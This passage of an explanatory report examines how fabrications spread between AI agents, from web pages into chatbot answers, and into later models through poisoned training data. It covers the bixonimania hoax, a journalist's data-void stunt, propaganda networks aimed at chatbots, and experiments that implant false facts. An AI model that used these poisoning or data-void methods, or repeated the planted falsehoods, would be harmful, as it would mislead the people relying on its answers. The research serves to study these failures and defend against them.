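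Harmful actions also rose by 15 percentage points on average when the models weren't asked for a rating. Yu and colleagues asked their agents for a verdict on the claim in every round, which may have made the agents more cautious than ones that come across the same claim while doing other work.

To test reliance, Yu and colleagues asked each honest agent for three recommendations after the ten rounds, such as which members of IVE to follow. The nonexistent option appeared in 15.3% of the answers from Claude Opus 5, 35.5% from GPT-5.5 and 75.8% from Qwen3-32B. When it appeared, it was usually the first of the three. The agents still had their memories, messages and search results in the prompt, so the test measures reliance on the falsehood while the evidence for it is still available.

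### False information in a debate

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which no agent had instructions to mislead the others. Three agents debated a question after one, two or all three of them had read a false passage. The questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge, and the agents ran on one of three open models.

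A group can look resistant to false information even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that an uninformed agent answers a two-option question correctly with probability p, and a misinformed one with probability q. If two uninformed agents and one misinformed agent vote independently, the majority is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, this is 0.64 + 0.128, or about 77%. The misinformed agent alone would be right 40% of the time, and the improvement comes entirely from the other agents outvoting it.

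Becker and colleagues compared debate with a vote among separate answers from the same model, with the same number of misinformed agents. When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. When most of the agents were misinformed, debate often helped, by up to 24 points when it ended with a vote.

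The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often, and so had more chances to change their answers. When two agents disagreed, an uninformed agent adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than it adopted another uninformed agent's. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

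A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents voted, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The reminder in Yu and colleagues' experiment helped less, perhaps because a warning works better when a model can answer from its own knowledge, and the agents had no other information about the Rowan.

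Becker and colleagues also had each model write false passages for the others, and Llama-3.3's passages did the least damage to every model that read them. Yu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 47.2% of claims when all agents were connected and the promoter was also Opus 5, but only 10.0% on a sample of 100 claims when the promoter was the much smaller Qwen3-8B. This gap may also come from the writing, with the stronger model producing more convincing articles. That is more likely than Opus 5 favouring text from its own model, because Becker and colleagues found little sign of such a preference in their three models.

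For the debates, the researchers used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. Average passages did considerably less harm, so these results apply to unusually effective misinformation.

### Errors that the agents made themselves

The experiments by Yu, Xu, Becker, Kanaan and their colleagues all use planted claims. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) comes closer to testing fabrications. Six agents running on different models answered 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Over five rounds, each agent read its neighbours' answers before answering again, so an agent's own mistake could enter another agent's prompt.

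Jamshidi models the chance that agent i adopts a claim from agent j as

P = s(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

where c is how confident j is in the claim, D is how much the two agents disagree, S is j's influence in the network, and the β terms set the weight of each factor. The function s turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The equation assumes that confident claims from well-connected agents spread more easily, so it is not itself evidence that they do.

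Without a defence, 11.8% of claims were hallucinations and the amplification factor was 1.34. Jamshidi also reports a reproduction number of 1.08. In the study of epidemics, a reproduction number above 1 means that each case leads to more than one new case on average. A defence that checked claims against outside sources and isolated unreliable agents reduced the hallucination rate to 7.2% and the reproduction number to 0.81. Some of that improvement could come from the fact-checking alone.

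The result is hard to interpret as transmission because different models can share the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets. The rise over five rounds would show transmission only if it exceeded the rise among agents that answered the same questions five times without reading each other's answers.

Repeated exchanges can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that hallucinations decreased at each step as text passed from one agent to the next. Factual accuracy and answer quality also declined, so the agents may have dropped both true and false information instead of correcting the errors.

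The errors that remain can become harder to find. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of agents that each rewrite the previous agent's output, hallucinations were detectable 72.0% of the time at the first stage and 50.9% three rewrites later. If one agent cites Hallworth and Idris in a literature summary and another turns the summary into ward guidelines, the two-day difference may remain in the guidelines without the reference.

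Counting how often a falsehood reappears can also exaggerate its spread, because an agent may repeat a false detail to report it as an error, for example by writing "the booking lists the wrong airport." *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and researchers had planted errors. The automatic judge had counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a hallucination.

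## Can it reach strangers through the public web?

A false claim on a public web page can reach strangers through a chatbot within about a day. In the clearest cases, people planted the claim on purpose. Yu and colleagues' agents searched a small simulated web, where the promoter's articles had little competition. On the real web, a false page may compete with thousands of others or with none.

### From a web page to a stranger's answer

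Suppose the physiotherapy student posts the essay that cites Hallworth and Idris, and a search engine adds the page to its index. A chatbot with web search may then retrieve the essay for a stranger who asks about evening light, repeat the two-day difference and link to the essay as its source. If the stranger publishes the answer, later searches can find two pages that support the claim.

Web search doesn't change the model's weights, so a page can change an answer within hours of going online and stops doing so once search engines drop it. Training takes much longer, because a developer has to collect the page, train a new model and release it. An investigator can find out which route a claim took by asking the question again with web search turned off. If the model still cites Hallworth and Idris, the reference is coming from its weights.

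A falsehood can reach strangers without going on to spread by itself. The average number of new pages that one false page leads to is

R = n × f × a × w

Here n is the number of relevant questions that people ask while the page is online, and f is the share of those questions for which the search returns the page. The share of the resulting answers that repeat the claim is a, and w is the share of those that someone publishes. With made-up values of 200 questions, 10%, 50% and 2%,

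R = 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.2

Ten strangers would read the claim, but five such pages would together lead to only about one new page, so the chain would soon end. R, the average number of new pages each page leads to, could rise if each new page made the claim easier to find or more convincing.

### An invented disease

The best-known test of this route involved a made-up disease called bixonimania, supposedly a discolouration of the eyelids that came from looking at screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on a report in Nature, recounts that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented it to see whether language models would filter out false medical information. In early 2024, the team published two blog posts about the disease and two preprints, which are studies posted online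 without review by other scientists.

The preprints were full of signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The text included the statement "this entire paper is made up" and a note of thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that on the same day Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease.

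Some of these answers are better evidence than others that the fake pages had reached the models. A chatbot could describe any unfamiliar disease as rare and intriguing if the user supplied the name. Mentioning blue light is stronger evidence, because nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests it. The evidence is strongest when the user described discoloured eyelids without naming the disease and the chatbot brought it up.

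Even then, the chatbots did not suggest the disease first. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the chatbots began with common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, they suggested other conditions and eventually bixonimania. A patient would have needed to give similar details to get the same diagnosis.

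Osmanovic Thunström designed the test to show how web text enters training data, but the timing suggests that the answers drew on web search instead. The first blog post went online on 16 March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May. The second preprint can't have influenced answers from April, and the first could have influenced only those from the last days of the month. The April answers therefore more likely came from the blog posts, which had been online for only a few weeks. That is very little time for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model.

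The invented disease then appeared in a medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this difference, the paper cited one of the fake preprints and described bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, which would explain the finding.

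The paper stayed in the literature for 16 months. The journal *Cureus* retracted it on 30 March 2026 over three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease (*Retraction*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026). The editors had lost confidence in the paper's accuracy and origin. Its authors disagreed with the decision.

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation made chatbots treat bixonimania as more credible, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she did not describe comparing chatbots' answers before and after the paper appeared. It is unclear how the reference got into the paper. If a chatbot suggested it, the false claim spread from a web page to a model, then to a journal, and perhaps from there to other models. The researchers could also have found the preprint in an ordinary search and cited it without reading it.

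The answers were still changing two years later. Victor Tangermann of the technology site Futurism reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up, then days later described it as real. A single answer is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has adopted or dropped a falsehood. After Nature described the hoax in April, several chatbots began to identify the disease as fake.

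### Questions that only one page answers

A single web page can be enough to spread a falsehood when no other page covers the topic. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes getting both systems to name him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. This took him about 20 minutes in February 2026.

He wrote an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that a blog post could change what chatbots tell other people. His article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and cited the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place.

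Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line. Because so few people were interested, Germain's page had almost no competition. This also limited the harm, since hardly anyone would have asked the question without knowing about his test.

Such a gap in what the web covers is called a data void. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that the falsehoods chatbots absorb and repeat are a greater danger than the ones they create. A fabrication can be both, because one model can create it and another can then absorb it from the web.

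An invented reference usually starts out in a data void. A stranger who asks a general question about light and recovery would probably get real studies, and the student's essay would have to outrank them to be seen. But someone who searches for "Hallworth and Idris" to check whether the article exists might find only the essay. A chatbot with web search could find the same essay and tell them that the article is real.

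Publicity can fill a data void quickly. On 25 February, an anonymous reader commenting on *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok. The answer called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion, explained that his article was a deliberate fake, and said that the major chatbots had picked up the claim within about 24 hours. That speed suggests they got it through search rather than training, despite the post's title.

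The Grok answer is only one reader's report, but news coverage of the hoax could explain it by giving search engines better pages to return. A fabrication that only one student has seen gets no such coverage, so its data void may last much longer.

### Inventions that began with a model

Invented references have entered published work. Retraction Watch, which tracks problems in scientific papers, reported on a World Bank paper about obesity trends that contained at least 14 fake references. A librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article did not exist. A hallucinated reference in a Springer Nature journal listed Retraction Watch's co-founder, Ivan Oransky, as an author.

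These are counts of errors in individual papers, so they don't show how common invented references are across the literature. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that reports of fake references had risen exponentially, but she gave no figures, and more reports could also mean that more people are checking. People can invent references too, so one fake reference doesn't prove that a model wrote it, but several in the same paper make a model a likely source.

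The cases show that fabricated references can get past authors, reviewers and editors and reach the public web, but not that another model later found one and cited it as real. To establish that, an investigator would need to find the published reference in the second model's search results, because the model might have invented the same reference independently.

In 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots repeated claims from 167 sites that were fronts for Russian propaganda, including the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". NewsGuard thought that AI tools had probably helped to write the sites' articles. This comes closer to the complete loop, because text from a model may have reached the web and then other models' answers. But people chose the false stories, and the models probably only helped to word them.

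Web search can also introduce new fabrications. Google's AI Overviews are short model-written answers shown above the ordinary search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions Washington University in St. Louis research that found about one in nine factual claims in these overviews had no support in the sources they cited. Most of the unsupported claims lacked citations, and a small fraction were fabrications. Google responded that an overview sometimes draws on several pages and can use results from additional searches.

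### False claims that have competition

Foreign propaganda can put a false claim on many pages, but the claim also competes with reliable reporting. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, aiming to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

Web search did not at first make chatbots more resistant to falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots in NewsGuard's yearly audit now answered every question. Many had gained web search, which improved some answers. But the chatbots also relied on unreliable outlets, sometimes mistook Russian imitations for long-established publications, and became more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news.

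In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and one that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

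The chatbots gave 180 answers to the 30 questions, and about three-quarters of those answers debunked the false story. To count as debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as a complete failure if it did none of these and as muddled if it did only some.

Meta AI gave a muddled answer when the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It credited the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did warn that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

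The researchers also compared the chatbots with four search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood without criticism. This test was easy, because a single reliable link was enough to pass, even if most users would never click on it. The chatbots still had fewer complete failures than the search engines.

Overall, AI summaries in search results debunked the stories more often than not, but they did worse than chatbots and failed completely more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries usually debunked the false story, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

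Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions affects how often ordinary users see propaganda, but it does not make the answers correct. After NPR contacted the companies, Google said it had updated some answers, and Bing stopped producing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft. Anyone who repeated the test later would get different results.

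The test suggests that current chatbots can often recognise a false story when the web also has good information about it. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those are the conditions for a fabrication in a data void, so the 75% figure is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would reject Hallworth and Idris.

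The figure also doesn't show how many of the failures came from the web. Half of the questions were worded as if the false story were true, so a chatbot could accept the premise without finding any page that supported it. The researchers could have estimated the effect of the pages by also asking about similar stories that nobody had published. If chatbots failed on 20% of the unpublished stories and 25% of the published ones, the pages would explain about 5 percentage points of the failure rate.

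Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful answers did, which suggests that those pages may have misled it. But some stories may have had more propaganda and fewer reliable reports, so the main problem could instead have been the lack of better sources.

### Before and after a correction

If false pages can change a model's answer, accurate pages should be able to correct it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began to test this in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, and they asked it again after publication.

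Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Of these entries, 33 date from before the fact check appeared, and many of them cover several models. Of the six from afterwards, five are errors that continued and one is a new error that Grok made when correcting an old one. Grok had wrongly attributed a remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, it withdrew the attribution but claimed that he was not the mayor.

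Many of the answers improved. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all treated a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and all three corrected the error. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to give the right answer about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models repeated the error.

Some of the errors appear to have been the models' own inventions, not claims already in circulation. Grok identified a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia as people trying to leave Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada. A fact check that gives the real location would correct both errors. But Full Fact chose the picture because a false claim about it was circulating, and fact-checkers are unlikely to notice a fabrication that appears only in private conversations.

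The results may not match what ordinary users see. Full Fact tested the models through developer interfaces, which OpenAI said differ from the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images, which could make the images harder to identify. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google checked this after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact checks could already have helped.

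Readers also can't calculate an error rate from the list, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total or how many it repeated. Nor can they conclude that the models corrected the remaining 28 entries.

Even a complete set of answers from before and after would not show how much the fact checks helped. Other news outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and companies may have updated their models. Some errors could also disappear by chance. If a model gives a wrong answer half the time, about half of its first-round errors will disappear in the second round without any new information.

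An answer that cites Full Fact is better evidence, because the article must have reached the model. To measure the average effect, however, researchers would need similar claims whose fact checks had not yet appeared, and would have to ask about both groups on the same days. Suppose that errors fall from 40% to 15% for claims with a published fact check, and from 40% to 25% for those without one. The effect of publication would then be

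(40 − 15) − (40 − 25) = 10 percentage points

The other 15 points of the improvement would have happened anyway.

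## Can a fabrication enter the weights of later models?

A fabrication can enter a later model's weights if it appears often enough in the training text. Researchers have shown this with planted claims, mostly in amounts far larger than a stray fabrication would reach. A falsehood in the weights can also last longer than one a model finds by search, because taking down the web page does not change a model that has already learned from it.

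### Three ways into the training text

Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. If the student's essay is in the archive, it still has to pass Dolma 3's filters, which check for things like language, length, repetition and writing quality. None of them checks whether a statement is true. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting claims in web comments. It found that 5.5% of pages containing a planted claim passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the filters removed most pages of both kinds.

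If its terms and the user's settings allow it, a company could train a model on the conversation in which a fabrication first appeared. The false statement would be in the assistant's reply, which is the part that chat training normally teaches a model to reproduce. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on synthetic conversations in which an assistant stated a false fact, and the model learned it. Training on both sides of the conversation worked about as well as training on documents, while training only on the assistant's replies worked less well. But the researchers wrote all of these conversations to reinforce one fact, whereas real chat logs might contain a given fabrication only once.

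Developers also use one model to write or rewrite training text for another. Rewriting can remove spam and odd formatting without removing a false claim. In tests by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of the planted factual claims kept their meaning after a model rewrote the text. When a model writes new documents, it can add its own fabrications, which can reach the next model without ever appearing on the public web.

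### When false text outnumbers true text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied what happens when a model that has already learned a fact keeps encountering a false version of it in further training. They took 52 questions with well-established answers and gave each a plausible false answer, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. They produced thousands of passages in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic writing, some with the true answer and some with the false one. They then continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on these passages alone.

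To see which answer a model preferred, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two:

ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A positive ΔLL means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. If it gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.1, ΔLL is about 1.8. If further training changes these to 0.2 and 0.4, ΔLL falls to about −0.7 because "tiger" is now more likely.

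| Share of passages with the false answer | Responses favouring the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports over 55% for the full range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only from 90% upward. The share of ambiguous responses usually stayed between 25% and 35%. The false answer therefore mostly replaced the true one without making the models less certain, so a detector that looks for uncertainty would detect little.

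The changes were often abrupt, with a long stable period followed by a rapid flip. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Each step used four passages, so the models had by then read about

4 × 1,000 / 52 ≈ 77

false passages per question. Early in training, the models could also defend the false answers coherently, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. Later, the answers stayed false but the explanations broke down into loops and fragments, which suggests that the heavy training had also damaged the models' writing.

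The 10% result is reassuring for facts such as the fastest animal, because true statements about cheetahs will always outnumber false ones. It is less reassuring for an invented article, because until somebody publishes a warning, every page that mentions Hallworth and Idris treats the article as real. The false share is then 100%, even if there is only one page. The small number of pages protects the model in that case, but the experiment doesn't test that protection because it left out the ordinary text that would normally surround those pages.

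### What makes a false fact take hold

A model may repeat a falsehood without using it for anything else. To test for wider use, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time. For each fact, a model wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another series of prompts turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages kept the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated answers.

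One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They didn't ask for the baking temperature, but the false one would change the results. For most of the false facts, the trained model used the falsehood in such tasks, and so did an ordinary model with a persuasive system prompt. Editing the weights directly, with a method that replaces one association at a time, worked poorly.

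When the researchers challenged the false fact, the prompted model often gave it up, while the model trained on documents usually kept it. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions that followed from the false fact, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade the second model instead. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test with Qwen3-32B.

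The method worked less well for falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The most plausible falsehoods were also the hardest to detect from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a classifier on this activity in a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It failed on all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and on three of five about earlier events. An invented journal article is similar to a false claim about later events, since nothing in the training text contradicts it.

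Two features of the scoring make these results look somewhat stronger than they otherwise would. The judge skipped answers that took neither side, so the rates cover only answers that took a side. The ordinary model also leaned towards many of the false claims about later events, partly because the true events had been surprising.

The researchers then examined which documents best taught a model a false fact. They started with documents that contradicted each other, mentioned the fact only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the fact more directly helped a lot, while making the documents look realistic helped much less. Naming real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. Varying the types of document had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on tasks that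 used the fact indirectly.

These findings suggest that the fabrications a model repeats consistently are the most likely to enter a later model. If the earlier model always attributes a two-day difference to Hallworth and Idris, the essays, forum posts and ward guidelines that mention them will contain the same claim. A later model will have no single claim to learn if the authors and the finding change from session to session, because those texts will contradict each other.

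### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Further training can damage a model even when the text is true, so a fair test of false text needs a control. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and the other on true versions of the same sentences. The amount of text, its order and the training schedule were the same for both.

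They then used the models' answers in a guessing game. Each board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The trained model never sees the whole board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the seven answers.

Each card has a different pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. If six of the model's answers match Paris and one doesn't, the Paris card has one mismatch and every other card has at least three, so the rule still picks Paris. For the rule to pick Berlin over Paris, the model's answers must match Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two with a tie-break. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

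The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country. The table shows four of them.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly, after false training | False capital picked in the game (truthful → false training) | True capital picked in the game (truthful → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
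| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The direct test compared the true and false capitals as endings to sentences such as "The capital of France is". Training on falsehoods succeeded almost completely on this test, but in the game it raised the share of false capitals by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points across the eight models.

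The rule's tolerance for a mistake explains some of this gap, but not all of it. On a single question that distinguished the two capitals, the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer that fit the false capital on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the truthfully trained models. It had learned to complete a sentence much better than to use the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar limit for new facts. A model trained repeatedly on one statement could recite the fact but often could not apply it. Eight times as many training steps did not help, but more varied examples did.

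Training on falsehoods also caused errors that looked unrelated to them. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choice of false capitals rose by only 10.3 points, so counting only those choices would miss more than half of the damage. If some of Gemma's answers fit Paris, the true capital, and others fit Berlin, the false one, the best match can be a third city.

### When the direct answer is still correct

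With 500 statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each, so an audit that asks for the capital would pass those facts. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which Qwen2.5-0.5B's choice changed from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 with the 1.5-billion-weight model. Between two truthfully trained models, there were only about 3 and 1.5 corresponding changes, respectively.

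The probabilities show how a fact can pass and still have changed. For the facts that Qwen2.5-0.5B passed, the false capital's score was 18.4 units below the true one's after truthful training and 0.15 below it after false training. The scores are natural logarithms per token, so the false capital went from about a hundred-millionth as likely as the true one to

e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86

times as likely. The direct question gives the same answer in both cases. An auditor who also compared the probabilities would see that the true answer was barely ahead.

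### A story that outlives its number

False text on the web is rarely one simple statement, so Tian and Rizoiu also trained Qwen3.5 on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

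The false posts supplied 100 passages, 1.76% of the training text. The researchers trained other models on corrected posts or neutral text for comparison. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so an audit that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15.

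To find out whether the number or the wording led to the false claim, the researchers varied them separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to claims of arson arrests in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that described charges led to no such claims with either number. A model could therefore learn the false claim about arrests even from passages that gave the correct number.

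A wrong number in training data can also cause errors after a model stops repeating it. When asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, models trained on false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies about a quarter of the way through training and in 3 of 48 at the end. The true figure is 24. The researchers also checked each reply against two cut-offs, 50 and 100, and a result was wrong if the reply was above the cut-off. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because other large numbers had replaced 183. But models trained on neutral text also gave 68 wrong results, so only about 18 of the 86 can be attributed to the false posts.

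The bushfire test covers one story and one model, with three training runs per condition. Results varied widely between runs. After training on false posts, claims of arson arrests appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. Still, the result suggests checking later models for the Hallworth and Idris finding as well as the citation. A later model might be unable to name the authors, journal or year, and still advise hospitals to dim the lights because patients go home sooner.

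### Retraining on the truth

If a falsehood entered through training, a developer might try to remove it by training on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu tried this with Qwen models that had been trained on false capitals in place of the true ones. After 2,048 training steps on true statements, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, they picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Models that received the same correction but no earlier false training picked it 88.4% of the time in the game.

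On 696 of 825 boards, the game ended with a wrong card even though the model preferred the true capital in all five versions of the direct test. An auditor who only asked for the capital would have concluded that these models were repaired.

However, this failure is not evidence that the false capitals had survived. The game ended with the false capital on only 25 boards, while random picks would have chosen it about

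825 / 8 ≈ 103

times. The models had largely lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct, and they also did badly on questions that did not depend on which of the two capitals they preferred. The combination of false training and correction had damaged how the models used the facts, without leaving them committed to the original falsehood.

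The order and form of training also seem to matter. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the models picked the true capital on 88.8% of boards before correction and 82.7% after. This is closer to the web, where a false claim about a well-known fact appears among many true ones. For Llama and Gemma, correction also harmed models that had never read false statements, so those tests cannot show whether the earlier falsehoods contributed to the harm.

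Leaving the false statements out of later training text did not remove them from the models. After another 2,048 steps on text that did not mention the countries, Qwen models began their answers with the false city in 146 of 165 cases, up from 121. Developers therefore can't assume that removing a fabrication from the next batch of training text will remove it from an existing model.

These results show that asking a model directly about a false claim can make it seem to have learned more or less from false text than it did. An audit also needs tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as drafting the ward's lighting schedule, and a comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on truthful text. Without that comparison, an auditor could mistake general damage from extra training for the effect of the falsehood.

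### Model collapse is a different problem

Concern about models learning from other models long centred on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text can drift away from the original data and eventually degrade (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, point out that such results come mainly from long chains of training or from replacing the original text with model output. They are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a new model is trained on a mixture of original and model-written text.

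Part of the problem is that rare content disappears. Suppose that one page in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and that the next model learns only from 1,000 pages written by the previous one. If each page mentions the fact with the same probability as before, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

If the fact does disappear, later models in the chain cannot learn it from that text.

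Collapse is as likely to remove a rare fabrication as a rare truth. It could therefore remove Hallworth and Idris along with many real articles, while a model that lost no variety could still cite them. A fabrication that the first model already produces often could instead take up a larger share of the text as the alternatives disappear. A measure of overall variety would not show whether a particular claim had disappeared or become more common.

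Alemohammad and colleagues also found that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked text. They had small models write without a prompt, then trained each on about 5 million tokens of its own output at a low learning rate. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved in reasoning, mathematics and programming, while Llama-3.2-1B improved only on some multiple-choice comprehension tests.

Qwen2.5-0.5B improved most when trained on its own writing, and next most on text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is newer and more capable, helped less, and text from Llama often made the model worse. A fabrication might likewise pass more easily between related models, but the study measured general ability and did not track individual claims. In a separate test, training on self-written text reduced word-for-word recall of earlier training passages by more than 95%. A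 model could lose the exact words of a falsehood but keep its meaning, as with the bushfire posts.

### How many repetitions a fact needs

The main objection to these experiments is that their doses are unrealistic. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and a stray fabrication may appear in them once. The doses in the studies differ widely:

| Study | Text about the planted claims | Share of the training text |
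|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 documents for one fact | Half of the documents |
| Churina and colleagues | About 900 passages per question | All of it, divided among 52 questions |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 100 passages | 1.76% |

By contrast, one 500-token essay in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3, makes up about one part in 30 billion.

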